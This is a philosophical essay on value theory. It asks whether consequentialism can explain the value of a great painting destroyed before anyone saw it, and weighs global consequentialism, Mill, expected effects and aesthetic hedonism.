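# Whether consequences can explain all value: pluralism and the case of the masterpiece destroyed unseen

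## The question and the case of the masterpiece destroyed unseen

Value theory is the branch of philosophy that studies which things are good and why. One popular idea is that things are good because of what they bring about. Medicine is good because it cures people, and a rule of the road is good because it prevents crashes. In ethics this idea appears as consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are. Some philosophers extend it beyond acts. In *How to be a consequentialist about everything*, Ord describes a "global" consequentialism that assesses acts, rules, motives and everything else by their consequences. "Everything else" seems to include poems, paintings and symphonies, for which the idea is harder to defend.

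In the case that causes the trouble, a painter works alone for years on a large canvas. The finished painting is great, as good as anything in the museums. She dies that night, and a fire destroys the canvas before anyone else sees it. Nobody knew what she was working on, so nobody mourns the picture, writes about it or paints differently because of it. Was it good?

The painting seems to have been good even though it burned within hours and nobody saw it. It was a great painting while it existed, and the fire destroyed it without making it any worse as a painting. Beardsley (1982), in *The Aesthetic Point of View*, imagines an exchange about a similar case, a bridge that has collapsed. One person says that it can't have been much good if it collapsed. Another replies that it was a most excellent bridge while it lasted, and that a short life doesn't cancel the praise. But if a thing's goodness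 consists in its results, the painting was worth no more than a blank canvas burned in the same fire.

### Some distinctions about value

A thing has instrumental value, as money does, when it leads to something else that is good. It has final value when it is good for its own sake, and pleasure is the standard example. It is hard to see how all value could be instrumental. If A is good only because it leads to B, and B only because it leads to C, the chain has to reach something good for its own sake, or nothing in it is good. So even someone who cares only about results must accept that some things have final value, and part of the dispute over the burned painting is whether a painting can be one of them.

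Philosophers long used "intrinsic value" to mean final value, but many now use it more narrowly, as Grant notes in *A sensible experientialism?* (2022), for the value a thing has through its own nature alone, regardless of its relations to other things. The two kinds of value differ if something can be good for its own sake partly because of its history or surroundings. Grant gives the example of an original painting and a perfect copy. The original may have more final value because it is imaginative and the copy is merely clever, even though the two look the same. Someone could likewise hold that paintings are good for their own sake, but only once somebody appreciates them. Their value would then be final but not intrinsic, and the burned canvas would have had none if nobody had yet appreciated it.

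Philosophers disagree about whether art has final value. In *Artworks are Not Valuable for Their Own Sake*, Stang rejects the claim that whatever has value as art is for that reason valuable for its own sake. Gentry replies in *Artworks are Valuable for Their Own Sake*, defending artworks as ends in themselves. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the canvas had final value, so the case starts from the weaker claim that it was good in some way.

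Judging an act right is also different from judging a thing good. If the painter ignored a sick neighbour to finish her picture, she may have acted wrongly, and the fire may make her choice look even worse, since nobody benefited from the neglect. But that is no reason to think the picture less good. Consequentialism in its ordinary form is a theory about acts, so a person can accept it and still think that beautiful objects are among the good results that acts ought to produce. The canvas is a special difficulty only for people who apply the same test to the canvas itself, and hold that a thing is as good as the results it actually has. We can call this view the actual-effects theory.

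The last distinction is between artistic merit and aesthetic value. Something has artistic merit if it is good art to some extent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Art* describes this as how good or bad something is as art, which excludes a sculpture's usefulness as a doorstop. Aesthetic value is broader. Grant points out that sunsets have it but have no artistic merit, because they are not art. Aesthetic value may not be limited to things people can see or hear, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) notes that Francis Hutcheson, in the eighteenth century, counted mathematical theorems among the objects of taste. The painter's canvas presumably had both artistic merit and aesthetic value, and some versions of the case keep only one of them.

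### The objection in steps

The case supports an argument against the actual-effects theory, for which "the lost-artwork objection" is a convenient name:

1. The painting was good.
2. The painting had no relevant effects.
3. If the actual-effects theory is true, a painting with no relevant effects has no goodness.
4. So the actual-effects theory is false.

This argument has no single author, but it has several precursors, including G. E. Moore's comparison of two worlds that nobody will ever see, one beautiful and one ugly. The closest is what Beardsley calls the unrecognized masterpiece problem, which he introduces with Thomas Gray's lines about the "gem of purest ray serene" in the dark caves of the ocean. He raises it as a difficulty for his own theory of aesthetic value and thinks he can answer it.

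The second premise includes the word "relevant" because the canvas did have effects. It reflected light onto the studio wall, fed the fire, and left ash on the floor. Nobody values a painting for these things. An effect is relevant if, according to the theory in question, it is good or bad or leads to something good or bad. For a hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only final good, the relevant effects are the pleasures and pains the canvas caused.

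Since the argument is valid, anyone who wants to keep the actual-effects theory must reject a premise. The bluntest way is to reject the first, by saying that the painting was no good because it did nothing for anyone, and that people feel otherwise out of a habit acquired from paintings they do get to see. Others reject the first premise for reasons that have little to do with effects. If art has value only on condition that somebody appreciates it, the painting had no value, because it burned before anyone appreciated it. Some philosophers think that "good" is always short for "good of its kind", so they will grant that it was a good painting but deny that it was good, full stop.

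The second premise looks weak because the painter saw the canvas every day for years. If she took satisfaction in it, that was an effect of the painting, and most theories would count it as relevant.

A consequentialist can also reject the third premise, even though it looks like a mere definition. She may say that her test applies to acts and tools, and that beautiful paintings are among the results. If beauty is a final good, a beautiful thing doesn't have to lead to anything further. This reply works, but anyone who gives it has stopped explaining the goodness of paintings by their effects, which was the aim the argument challenged.

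Other philosophers, such as Beardsley, accept all four lines but think the argument does not bear on their view. On Beardsley's account, an object's aesthetic value is the value it has because of its capacity to provide aesthetic gratification, the kind of satisfaction people get from attending to the unity and qualities of a complex whole. He says explicitly that this value is neither the sum nor the average of the gratification people have actually obtained. The canvas therefore had aesthetic value, because it had this capacity. Peacocke (2020) reasons in the same way in *Let's be Liberal*. She observes that if aesthetic value depended on actual experiences, a landmark that nobody ever experienced could have none, which seems wrong to her. She therefore bases aesthetic value on possible experiences.

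### Three claims that the case might be thought to refute

The replies from Beardsley and Peacocke show how easy it is to use the case against the wrong claim. People may take it to refute the claim that value lies in actual effects, that value lies in experience, or that there is only one basic kind of good. These claims are independent, but they seem to depend on one another because hedonists about art have often held all three.

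Suppose someone thinks that paintings are good so far as they lengthen lives, say by lowering museum visitors' blood pressure. On this theory, a painting's value depends on its actual effects, not on what looking at it is like. Beardsley ties aesthetic value to experience but denies that the actual amount of experience matters. A painting that burned before anyone saw it directly challenges the first theory, but it challenges Beardsley's only if the story is changed so that nobody *could* have had the experience.

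The claim that there is only one basic good is the least relevant to the case. Philosophers call this claim value monism. Its denial, value pluralism, holds that there are several basic kinds of good and none reduces to another. Someone who thinks that beauty is the only thing good for its own sake is a monist, if an odd one, and the burned canvas is no objection to her view. The canvas is a problem for some pluralists, though. If someone thinks that pleasure, knowledge and friendship are three separate final goods, and that everything else is good only so far as it produces them, she has as much trouble with the case as a hedonist does. Peacocke's position doesn't fit the usual grouping either. She holds that any value in a correct and complete experience of an object can count towards its aesthetic value, whether or not the experience is a pleasure. One can accept that many things besides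 pleasure make experiences worth having and still think that a painting's aesthetic value depends wholly on experience.

The argument from the canvas to pluralism needs at least two more steps. The first is to show that the canvas was good for its own sake, which doesn't follow from its being good while unseen. Beardsley grants value to the gem in the ocean cave, yet Stang lists him among the philosophers who deny that artworks are valuable for their own sake. The second is to show that this final value is a different basic good from whatever makes pleasure or knowledge worth having. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second.

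### Variants of the case

The story as told leaves some details open, and the theories disagree about which of them matter.

Even if nobody else saw the masterpiece, the artist did. Harvey (2021), in *Destroy the 'Mona Lisa' for an NFT?*, asks students to consider a piece of art that no one besides the artist ever saw. An actual-effects theorist can say that such a piece was good because of what it gave its maker. But the maker's satisfaction is a poor guide to the quality of the work. An incompetent painter may love his bad picture while a gloomy master dislikes her best one, and if both pictures burn before anyone else sees them, the theory ranks the bad one higher. Beardsley mentions a story by Balzac that comes close to this. A master works alone for years on his greatest painting and, in his delusion, ruins it by adding too many brush strokes. His fellow painters are appalled when they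 finally see it. If he was happy with the canvas while he worked, a theory that looked only at his happiness would have to praise the ruined painting. So the actual-effects theorist can point to the work's effect on its maker, but that effect is hardly a match for the work's value.

The case can also be changed so that even the maker never experiences the work. Imagine a composer who works out a symphony by applying rules to columns of notes, one part at a time. He never plays the score or hears it in his head, and then it burns. The music was superb, either by luck or because the rules were excellent. Since nobody has experienced the work, the second premise is now much safer, but the first is harder to defend. People admire a great symphony partly for what the composer managed to do, and this composer did not know what he was making. Anyone who thinks the value of art lies in achievement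 will rate the unheard score well below the painter's canvas.

Whether anybody could have seen the work matters to some theories of value but not to others. Let us suppose that the studio door was unlocked and a neighbour could have walked in an hour before the fire. This makes no difference to a theory about actual effects, since the neighbour stayed at home. But theories about capacity or possible experience can then easily account for the painting's value, because a visitor could have found it rewarding to look at.

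This is harder if looking at the work would have destroyed it. Suppose the painter mixes and applies her pigment in the dark, and it turns black as soon as light touches it. Grant reports a more violent version from Watkins and Shelley's *Response-Dependence about Aesthetic Value* (2012). Leonardo completes a masterpiece with a stroke of paint that reacts with the canvas and emits a ray of light. The ray kills him before he sees the finished painting, and it would kill anyone else who tried to see it. The case is used against the view that something has aesthetic value if and only if it would bring about the appropriate response in appropriate observers under appropriate conditions. This painting would bring about no response in anyone, but it might have great aesthetic value. Grant defends a theory based on experience, though he admits that he dislikes such theories. He answers that there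 can be a fact about how good an experience would be even if trying to have it would kill you. That may be right, but the experience he needs is now far from anything that could happen in front of the canvas, and it is fair to wonder what is left of the idea that the painting is good because of what it offers viewers.

The most extreme case is a world in which no being able to appreciate anything ever exists. Such a world has no painter and so no burned canvas, but it could contain Gray's gem or a mountain range at dawn. Without an artist, there is no artistic merit, skill, expression or achievement to consider, only aesthetic value. A person could therefore consistently be quite sure about the value of the painter's canvas and have no view about that of the mountains.

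### Works that people really lost

Many artworks have been destroyed. *Lost art* (Charney, 2020) describes several, but none of them meets all the conditions of the case.

Ingres kept in his studio a nude of his first wife, who had died. When he remarried, his new wife objected to the painting, and it disappeared. Charney leaves open whether Ingres disposed of it or passed it on. Either way, it was not unseen, since Ingres and his second wife both knew it and a daguerreotype of 1852 shows it in the studio. It also had effects, at least on the marriage.

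John Baldessari burned his earlier paintings in 1970 and made an installation, *Cremation Project*, from the ashes. He knew the works, and their destruction had a large effect because it produced another work of art. The destruction of Tomaž Schlegl's wooden statue resembling Donald Trump, which arsonists burned in the Slovenian town of Moravče in January 2020, had even more effects. The fire made international headlines and delighted Schlegl, who had planned from the start to burn the statue and thought it incomplete until it burned. In both cases, an actual-effects theorist can point to many effects of the destruction.

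A longer search through the archives would probably not turn up a real case, because it is hard to show both that a work was great and that it reached nobody. To have evidence that a lost work was good, a historian needs a witness, a photograph, a sketch or a surviving fragment, and each of these is a sign that the work reached somebody. Charney calls the vanished Ingres a masterpiece, for example, and a photograph of it survives. Philosophers therefore have to invent the case and stipulate that the canvas was great.

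An actual-effects theorist may complain that the stipulation assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. The fairest reply is to stipulate facts that both sides can accept and leave the verdict open. We can suppose that the burned canvas looked exactly like some acknowledged masterpiece. But Arthur Danto argued, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that for most artworks one can imagine a second work that looks identical but differs in artistic value. So the stipulation also has to cover how the painter made her canvas: the problems she set herself, what she knew of earlier painting, and what she did that nobody had done before. The question is then whether the absence of viewers makes the painting any less valuable.

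The closest real test is a case in which the work survived. Franz Kafka asked that after his death his friend Max Brod burn all his manuscripts. Brod judged that disobeying would serve the collective good, and published them. People usually praise him for what generations of readers have received from them, which suits the actual-effects theory very well. But the manuscripts did not change when Brod sent them to a publisher. If they were already great while unpublished, their greatness did not depend on their later effects, and burning them would have destroyed it.

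## Judging everything by its consequences

Someone who thinks that only results matter will not be persuaded by the claim that Kafka's manuscripts were already great before Brod published them. She will ask what their greatness amounted to while nobody was reading them. A general theory supports her question, and we should consider that theory before counting the burned canvas against it.

### Why stop at acts?

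Ordinary consequentialists rank outcomes from better to worse, then rank acts by the outcomes they would lead to. But motives, laws, habits and the weather also make the world better or worse, so it is unclear why only acts should be judged this way. Jeremy Bentham, one of the first utilitarians (consequentialists who take happiness to be the only final good), wrote in a passage Ord quotes that motives, like everything else that isn't itself pleasure or pain, are good or bad only because of their effects. Derek Parfit later judged beliefs, emotions, eye colour and the climate in the same way, and Kagan (2000), in *Evaluative Focal Points*, added atoms, sewer systems and suns. None of these lists includes paintings, but it would be strange to judge suns by their consequences and not paintings.

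The main rivals within consequentialism judge one kind of thing directly by its consequences and everything else by its relation to that thing. Rule consequentialists, for example, hold that the best rules are those whose widespread adoption would have the best results, and that an act is right if it complies with those rules. Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Global Consequentialism*, argue that such theories overlook some consequences. If you know that a friend is benevolent, you feel reassured, whether or not she ever does anything for you. If you know that a colleague takes promises seriously, you can plan around agreements you haven't made yet. Judging motives and rules only by the acts they lead to leaves out these benefits, just as judging paintings only by the acts they inspire leaves out the pleasure of looking at them.

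This is a good argument against privileging one kind of thing and judging the rest by their contribution to it. But McElwee (2020), in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, points out that it doesn't work against a mixed theory, which judges acts by their consequences and other things by a separate standard.

Ord gives the view its most exact form. He starts from Kagan's point that a rule has results only when people teach, obey, flout or laugh at it. So before we can rank rules by their results, we have to say what is to happen to them. Ord calls this a role, and thinks everything needs one before it can be ranked this way. For example, we can ask which motives it would be best for Jane to have, to aspire to or to renounce, and the answers may differ. His principle is roughly that, for any two things x and y and any role r, x is better than y in r if and only if putting x in r would have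 a better outcome than putting y in r.

The rule needs one restriction, because two things can sometimes fill a role together. Suppose we compare a historical atrocity with the scratching of a finger, in the role of happening, and nobody in fact scratched the finger. If the atrocity were to happen, history would be as it was. If the scratching were to happen, we would have the same history, atrocity included, plus a scratch. If the scratch made things slightly worse, it would rank below the atrocity. Ord avoids this by comparing only real alternatives, meaning that if either filled the role, the other would not.

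Ord's rule ranks paintings for each role they might have, but it doesn't rank them apart from all roles. One picture may be the best to hang in a hospital ward and another the best to print on a stamp, while a third is so bad that it is the best to burn for warmth. To get the actual-effects theory, we have to add that a painting is exactly as good as the outcome it produces in the role it happens to have. The burned canvas's role was to be painted in private and destroyed that night, and a blank canvas would have done just as well. The canvas is worthless on this theory only because of the added claim, which Ord's rule doesn't require.

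Some global consequentialists would not want to apply their view to paintings. Pettit and Smith speak of the *right* motives and the *right* rules, whereas Parfit and Kagan keep words like "ought" for acts and call other things better or worse. Greaves (2020), in *Global consequentialism*, defends the view for every type of thing that can be morally right or wrong, such as decision procedures, character traits and public moral codes. A painting doesn't seem to be one of these. She is also unsure whether her view is any better than one that simply stresses the importance of assessing the *value* of all these things. Global consequentialism conflicts with the case of the canvas only when it is read as a claim about value.

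### Mill's three aspects of an action

John Stuart Mill was a utilitarian who thought Bentham's way of judging things was too narrow. In his essay on Bentham, he says that we can judge every human action morally, as right or wrong, aesthetically, as beautiful or the reverse, and sympathetically, as lovable or not. According to Mill, only the moral judgment depends on the action's foreseeable consequences. The other two depend on the qualities that the action is evidence of. A lie is wrong because it misleads people, but it is also mean, because it comes from not daring to face the consequences of telling the truth.

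Mill's best example is Brutus, the Roman who sentenced his own sons to death for conspiracy. Mill thinks Brutus acted rightly, because he was enforcing a law on which his country's freedom depended. The act was also admirable, since it took rare patriotism and self-control, but it was not lovable. If one of the sons had joined the plot out of affection for the other, that would have been lovable, though neither moral nor admirable. Mill complains that Bentham wrote as if the moral aspect were the only one. Bentham even objected to the phrases "good taste" and "bad taste", because he thought it insolent to praise or condemn people for likings that did no harm.

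So far Mill seems to admit that consequences settle only one of three questions, but *A System of Logic* also puts all practical ends under a single standard. Its "Art of Life" has three departments: morality, prudence and aesthetics. Aesthetics covers what is beautiful or noble in people's works as well as in their conduct. People who practise a particular art take its end for granted. Builders assume that it is desirable to have buildings, and architects assume that it is desirable for them to be beautiful or imposing. We therefore need a standard to judge whether these ends are worth pursuing, and how far. Mill thinks there can be only one, because otherwise the same conduct might pass one standard and fail another, and we would need a further principle to decide between them. His standard is whether something promotes the happiness of all sentient beings.

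The two texts can be reconciled. Mill says that happiness justifies and controls all our other aims, not that it is the only thing people should aim at. He thinks people should pursue nobility of character even when it makes them somewhat less happy, because the world will be happier if they have that aim, and that happiness also determines what counts as nobility. So courage is admirable because of what it generally does for people, and a particular act is admirable because it shows courage, whatever its results.

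A follower of Mill could treat the canvas in the same way, saying that it was beautiful because of its composition and colour, and that beauty is worth caring about because people who live among beautiful things are happier. This is much more believable than the claim that the picture was no better than a blank canvas. It explains why people should care about beauty in general, but leaves unclear in what sense this picture, which made nobody happier, was *good* as well as beautiful. The argument about the umpire doesn't help here, because people need an umpire when they have to decide between ends, and after the fire nobody has anything to decide about the canvas.

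### Two paintings

Suppose painting A hangs in a museum, where 10,000 visitors see it and each gets 2 units of good from it, whether that good is pleasure, insight or whatever else the consequentialist thinks is good in itself. Painting B would give each of the same visitors 5 units, but it burns before anyone sees it. If we judge the paintings by their actual effects, A scores 20,000 and B scores 0, so A is the better painting.

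That is hard to believe, since every one of those visitors would have gained more from B. Actual effects are a poor guide even when nothing is destroyed. If a picture of a kitten gives a million people a tenth of a unit each, it scores 100,000, twice what B would have scored if it had survived and hung in the museum. The kitten picture may well do more good than a masterpiece in a quiet town, but nobody would conclude that it is the better picture.

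Consequentialists about acts face this difficulty in another form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus has a freak accident and the teenager dies. If only actual consequences count, Alice acted wrongly. Some utilitarians accept this but say that nobody should blame her. Others judge her act by its expected consequences, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

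The same revision helps painting B. Suppose B has a 20 per cent risk of burning and A is safe. B then has an 80 per cent chance of yielding 50,000, so its expected score is 40,000, against 20,000 for A. If B does burn, that is bad luck and does not lower its score. This is also the right calculation for a patron deciding which painting to commission.

| Basis of the score | Painting A | Painting B |
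|---|---|---|
| Actual effects, B burns | 20,000 | 0 |
| Expected effects, 20 per cent risk of fire | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Expected effects, 60 per cent risk of fire | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected effects, fire certain | 20,000 | 0 |

But the score doesn't measure how good the painting is. B scores higher than A if the risk of fire is 59 per cent and lower if it is 61 per cent, although the only difference between the two cases may be the wiring in the studio. If the fire is certain, B scores zero again. So expected effects can account for the value of a painting destroyed by bad luck, but not of one that was certain to be destroyed.

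It is also unclear whose expectations should count. The painter thinks her studio is safe. Her landlord, who has seen the wiring, puts the risk of fire at 90 per cent, which gives B a score of 5,000. Consequentialists have distinguished the consequences an agent foresees from those she could have foreseen and those that are objectively likely. Any of these could be used to score B, but each makes the painting's value depend on someone's information or on the state of the building. We could get the verdict we want by leaving the fire out of the calculation. The obvious reason for doing so is that a fire has no bearing on how good a painting is, and we did not learn this from expected effects. If the consequentialist says that B is better because of what it *would* give to anyone who saw it, she is relying on an unexercised capacity rather than on actual or expected effects.

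She can also reply that her theory was never meant as a method for judging pictures. Most consequentialists distinguish a criterion from a decision procedure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, the laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers don't calculate forces before a shot. In a chapter on the laws of war, Greaves (2020) suggests something similar about rights. If people have a right to something, that partly means others have reason to provide it even when doing so won't lead to better results. Yet running international affairs by a system of rights might still be best on consequentialist grounds, if it tends to have better results. Likewise, it might be best for critics to study the canvas and ignore fires and attendance figures, because they will probably find good pictures sooner that way, and more people will enjoy them.

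That may be true, but it only shows that the practice of criticism is useful. If the actual-effects theory is true, a critic who follows this practice is wrong when she says that B is better than A, and the theorist has only explained why it is good that she makes this mistake.

### Counting the painting as part of the outcome

Another reply is that the canvas did make a difference, because the world had a great painting in it for a few hours. On this view, the painting's existence could count as part of its outcome.

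In *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, Muñoz (2020) discusses this kind of reply as it applies to acts. He distinguishes an act's narrow outcome, its downstream effects, from its broad outcome, which includes the act itself. In a well-known case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. The narrow outcome of pushing him is one death instead of five. Some consequentialists still agree with common sense that pushing him is wrong, and they reach this verdict by counting the killing itself as a further bad part of the outcome.

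Whether we need broad outcomes to account for the canvas depends on what we are judging. If we are judging the painter's years of work, the canvas is a downstream effect of that work, so a consequentialist who counts beauty as a final good does not need broad outcomes. The consequentialist G. E. Moore, for example, counted beauty and knowledge as final goods alongside pleasure.

Things change if we are judging the canvas. Its narrow outcome is still some reflected light and some ash, so its outcome is good only if we include the canvas itself. But then the canvas was good because its outcome was good, and its outcome was good because it contained a good canvas. The first half of this explanation adds nothing. The painting's goodness explains the outcome's goodness, whereas on the actual-effects theory the outcome's goodness should explain the painting's. If this counted as explaining value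 by effects, anyone who thinks something is good for its own sake could claim to have explained its value by its effects.

Muñoz's own objection to the consequentialist on the footbridge concerns the motivation for consequentialism. He thinks the view is compelling only if we see acting as producing outcomes. If to act is just to make the world go one way rather than another, it is hard to see what besides the outcome could make an act right or wrong. But a consequentialist who says that killing is bad in itself, even when it leads to fewer deaths, distinguishes between acts in a way this picture doesn't allow, and so undercuts her own reason for being a consequentialist.

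This objection doesn't apply to Moore. A canvas is not an act, so he can add beautiful objects to the list of things worth producing without changing his account of action. But someone who wants to judge *everything* by its effects has a similar problem. Her view is attractive because it says that things matter for the difference they make to something else, usually somebody's life. If she accepts that the canvas matters just because it exists, she has given up that idea for canvases and must give a reason to keep it for motives and characters.

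Counting the painting's existence doesn't even give a good measure of its quality. Suppose a masterpiece adds 10 units of good to the world for each year it exists, and a mediocre picture adds 1. A masterpiece that burns after a day has added less than a thirtieth of a unit, and the mediocre picture overtakes it after ten days. If we say instead that the contribution doesn't depend on how long a picture lasts, then it would make no difference to the value of the world if every museum burned down tomorrow, provided the paintings had existed at all.

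### A failed rescue, an unused kindness and an unread proof

A consequentialist might suspect that all this trouble comes from romantic ideas about art. If so, she should have less trouble with other kinds of evaluation.

Suppose a woman swims out through heavy surf to save a drowning boy. A wave pulls him under before she reaches him, and she barely gets back to the beach. If we judge her swim by its actual effects, it was worth less than staying on the beach. We get a much more plausible verdict by considering its expected effects. If she had one chance in three of saving him and ran only a small risk herself, the attempt was well worth making.

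The consequentialist does better with this case than with the canvas, because our opinion of a rescue depends on its chances. If the woman could see from the shore that the boy was already dead, we would hesitate to praise her, and might call her reckless. We don't think less of the painting when we hear that the fire was certain. Still, chances don't account for everything we think about her. If another swimmer set out with the same odds, but only because the boy's father was rich, the expected good would be the same, yet we would admire the woman more. A global consequentialist will say that we are judging their motives, and that concern for strangers generally does more good than greed.

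Someone who judges everything by its consequences has to explain the value of motives that never have any effect. A kind lighthouse keeper, for example, spends his whole adult life alone on a rock. He would help anyone who needed it, but nobody comes. Julia Driver, whose account McElwee discusses, holds that virtues are traits that *systematically* promote good consequences. This looks like a good answer, because kindness usually does a lot of good and the keeper's isolation is an exception. A similar defence doesn't work for the canvas, even though great paintings usually do a lot for people. The canvas belongs to many classes, including paintings that burn in studios, and we put it among the great ones because of its quality. If its effects are to explain its quality, we can't use its quality to choose which class to judge it by.

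McElwee's main objection to Driver is that traits can have good effects without being virtues. Suppose a powerful demon arranged things so that malice systematically did good. People would then have a practical reason to become malicious, but wishing suffering on others would still be a vice. A consequentialist may reply that our feelings about malice formed in a world where it does harm, and that we shouldn't trust them in a world where it does good. That is a fair reply to the demon example, but McElwee also gives a more ordinary one, obeying the law out of fear of punishment. Fear may make people obey good laws more reliably than nobler motives do. If so, we should encourage this fear, but it would still be odd to call it a virtue.

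One clear attraction of Driver's account is that it explains mixed feelings. Thornley, in *Is Global Consequentialism More Expressive Than Act Consequentialism?*, considers a surgeon, Sarah, who secretly kills a healthy person and uses the organs to save five patients. Given suitable details, consequentialists have to say that she acted rightly, but even they may be uneasy about her. A global consequentialist can say that the act was right and the motives wrong, because ruthless people do harm in most situations. Thornley replies that someone who judges only acts can explain the unease just as well. People usually become ruthless by acting ruthlessly, and they usually go on acting that way, so Sarah's act is evidence that she has acted wrongly before and will do so again.

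The argument depends on Sarah's motives being connected to her other acts. Thornley says that if her ruthlessness neither came from ordinary acts nor affects them, the explanation fails. But then the global consequentialist has no complaint about her motives either, unless they have other effects, such as making her miserable. Thornley suggests that this may be what we want, because whole-hearted approval of Sarah would no longer seem out of place.

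The lighthouse keeper counts against this suggestion, though. His kindness is as cut off from the world as Sarah's ruthlessness would be, yet people who admire kindness will still think better of him than of a cruel man in the same position.

A retired mathematician proves a theorem, writes down the proof and dies, and someone throws the pages away. The proof was sound, meaning that its premises were true and each step followed, and publishing it would not have made it sounder. The consequentialist can agree, because soundness is a logical property and not a kind of goodness. She claims only that the *value* of a sound proof lies in what it does for people. That reply seems reasonable, but the proof also gave its author a good reason to believe the theorem, and whether a belief is justified looks like an evaluative matter.

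Beliefs have effects, so a global consequentialist should be willing to judge them by those effects. McElwee imagines two detectives trying to work out whether Jones committed a murder. One says there is good reason to believe Jones did it, because Jones is already in a cell and the detective would sleep better if he believed the murderer was locked up. This is absurd. The detective may have a reason to *make himself* believe it, if he can, but that is a reason to act and has no bearing on whether Jones is guilty.

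Some philosophers therefore judge beliefs only by a special kind of consequence, such as how many true beliefs they lead to, or the ratio of true beliefs to false ones, so a good night's sleep no longer counts. McElwee leaves this view aside because it uses one good for beliefs and another for acts, while global consequentialists want a single account of the good. The view also seems open to a version of the same objection. Suppose a baseless conviction that Jones is guilty would keep the detective at work, and he would then learn a hundred true things about the case. The conviction would lead to many true beliefs, but there would still be no evidence against Jones. A defender could look instead at how reliably a way of forming beliefs leads to truth. That would deal with the case of the unread proof, since careful proof is very reliable, but she would still have a separate standard for beliefs.

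### What there is reason to feel

McElwee thinks consequentialism can't easily account for many ethical judgements because they are partly about what there is reason to *feel*. We can know that people have reason to be sad when they are bereaved, or disappointed when they lose a cup semifinal, without asking whether these feelings will do any good. If a tyrant's henchmen will torture you to death unless you admire him, you have an excellent reason to try to admire him, but that doesn't make him any more admirable. McElwee adds that the two kinds of reason can't sensibly be combined into an overall verdict, because how to feel about the tyrant and what feelings to cultivate are separate questions.

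On this view, to call a trait a virtue is to say there is reason to admire it. Judgements of moral wrongness are similarly tied to blame. A man who gives a third of his spare income and three evenings a week to the poor could do more, but it would be absurd to blame him, so it is hard to believe he is acting wrongly.

McElwee does not discuss the burned canvas, but his argument extends to it easily. Calling a painting great means at least partly that it merits admiration, and a painting can merit admiration it never gets. The fire gave nobody a reason to admire painting B less, though it did give a patron a reason not to pay for it. That reason fits McElwee's conclusion that consequentialism is most plausible as a theory of reasons for action. He suggests that when consequentialists talk about the best climate, we can take them to mean the climate we should choose if we could. The sums about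 paintings A and B make sense if we read them the same way, as advice about which painting to commission.

The argument may even be a problem for consequentialism about acts. McElwee mentions John Skorupski's principle that whatever gives us reason to have a feeling also gives us reason to do what the feeling prompts. If a performance deserves admiration, for instance, there is reason to applaud. On this principle, a neighbour who saw the canvas burning might have had some reason to pull it out, even if he knew that nobody would ever see it again. A consequentialist can accept that such reasons exist and still hold that people always have most reason to do what has the best results.

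Consequentialists can resist McElwee's argument by treating blame as something people do, and recommending that we criticise or shun wrongdoers whenever that has good effects. McElwee answers that this explains when we should punish someone, but not whether he deserves our resentment. Consequentialists can also treat the fit between feelings and their objects as a good to be maximised. McElwee leaves that idea open, but it seems to have the same defect as counting the canvas in its own outcome, because we would already have to know which feelings fit which objects and could not learn this from the consequences.

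Sepielli gives a bolder reply in *Consequentialism and the Evaluation of Action qua Action*. He accepts that we can judge a belief as a belief, or an action as an action, by standards that belong to that kind of thing. But he thinks some standards have more authority than others. A quarterback may know which play is best by the standards of football, but if he followed those standards when he ought, all things considered, to do something else, he would be making a fetish of football. This is because, Sepielli argues, the standards of football are narrow. The idea of a good football play excludes some considerations in advance, so contributing to world peace can't make one play better than another.

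He then argues that even the standard of what we ought to do is narrow, because we use it to judge actions *as actions*. The broadest standard is whether it is good or fortunate that something exists or happens. We use it when we say that it would be good if a cold went away, or bad if a burst of gamma rays hit the Earth. Sepielli thinks that actions do well by this standard to the extent that they have good consequences. A consequentialist who accepts this can agree with McElwee about admiration. She can say that B was the better painting and deserved more admiration, but that it is more fortunate that A existed.

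This is probably her best answer, and much of it is easy to accept, including that A did more good than B. But she has now granted that B was better in a way that its effects don't explain, adding only that this way of being better carries less authority. Sepielli's argument also doesn't show that effects alone decide whether it is fortunate that a painting exists. His broadest standard has its authority because it excludes nothing in advance, so it can't exclude the possibility that it was good for the world to contain a great painting, even for one night and with nobody looking. To rule that out, she needs a separate argument about which things are good for their own sake.

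## Art as good for the pleasure or experience it can give

A consequentialist might supply that argument by saying that only experiences are good for their own sake, so a painting matters only for what people get from looking at it. Many philosophers of art agree about paintings, whether or not they are consequentialists. They accept aesthetic hedonism, the view that aesthetic value is a kind of value because the things that have it give pleasure when people experience them properly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is still the prevailing view, and it met almost no opposition before the 21st century. The broader hedonism of Bentham and Mill, which bases all value on pleasure, has kept much less of its influence.

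Aesthetic hedonism easily explains why people bother with art. If a woman says she goes to concerts because she enjoys them, her reason needs no further explanation. The view also seems better able than the actual-effects theory to explain the value of the burned canvas, because most hedonists value a painting for the pleasure it *can* give, whether or not it ever gives any.

### Beardsley's two formulas

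Beardsley's first formula bases an object's aesthetic value on its capacity to provide aesthetic gratification. He notices that this makes overrated works hard to explain. People can underrate a work by getting less from it than it can give, but they can't get more than it can give, so it seems that nobody can overrate anything. If a tourist weeps with joy at a dull fresco because he takes it for a Michelangelo, the fresco evidently had the capacity to make him weep, so by this formula he hasn't overrated it.

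Beardsley therefore adds that the gratification counts only when people have "correctly and completely experienced" the object. The tourist has not experienced the fresco correctly, so if it gives him 9 units of pleasure and would give 2 to someone who saw it for what it is, only the 2 count towards its value. This condition also applies to artists who misjudge their own work. Balzac's deluded master was happy with a canvas he had ruined, but he didn't see what was on it, so his happiness doesn't count in its favour.

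Two people may both see a picture accurately and only one of them enjoy it. Van der Berg, in *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics*, describes a range of views about what then sets the standard for a work's value. They run from the view that each viewer sets his own standard, so that nobody is ever wrong, to the view that the standard is what ideal critics would jointly conclude. Most hedonists hold the latter. They often call these critics "true judges", after an essay by David Hume, and suppose them to be perfectly suited to getting aesthetic pleasure. Some philosophers complain that ordinary people can't know what such critics would recommend. Van der Berg replies that hedonists use the critics to say what a work's value consists in, and need not offer them as a guide for museum visitors. This reply helps hedonists account for the value of the burned canvas, which no critic ever saw.

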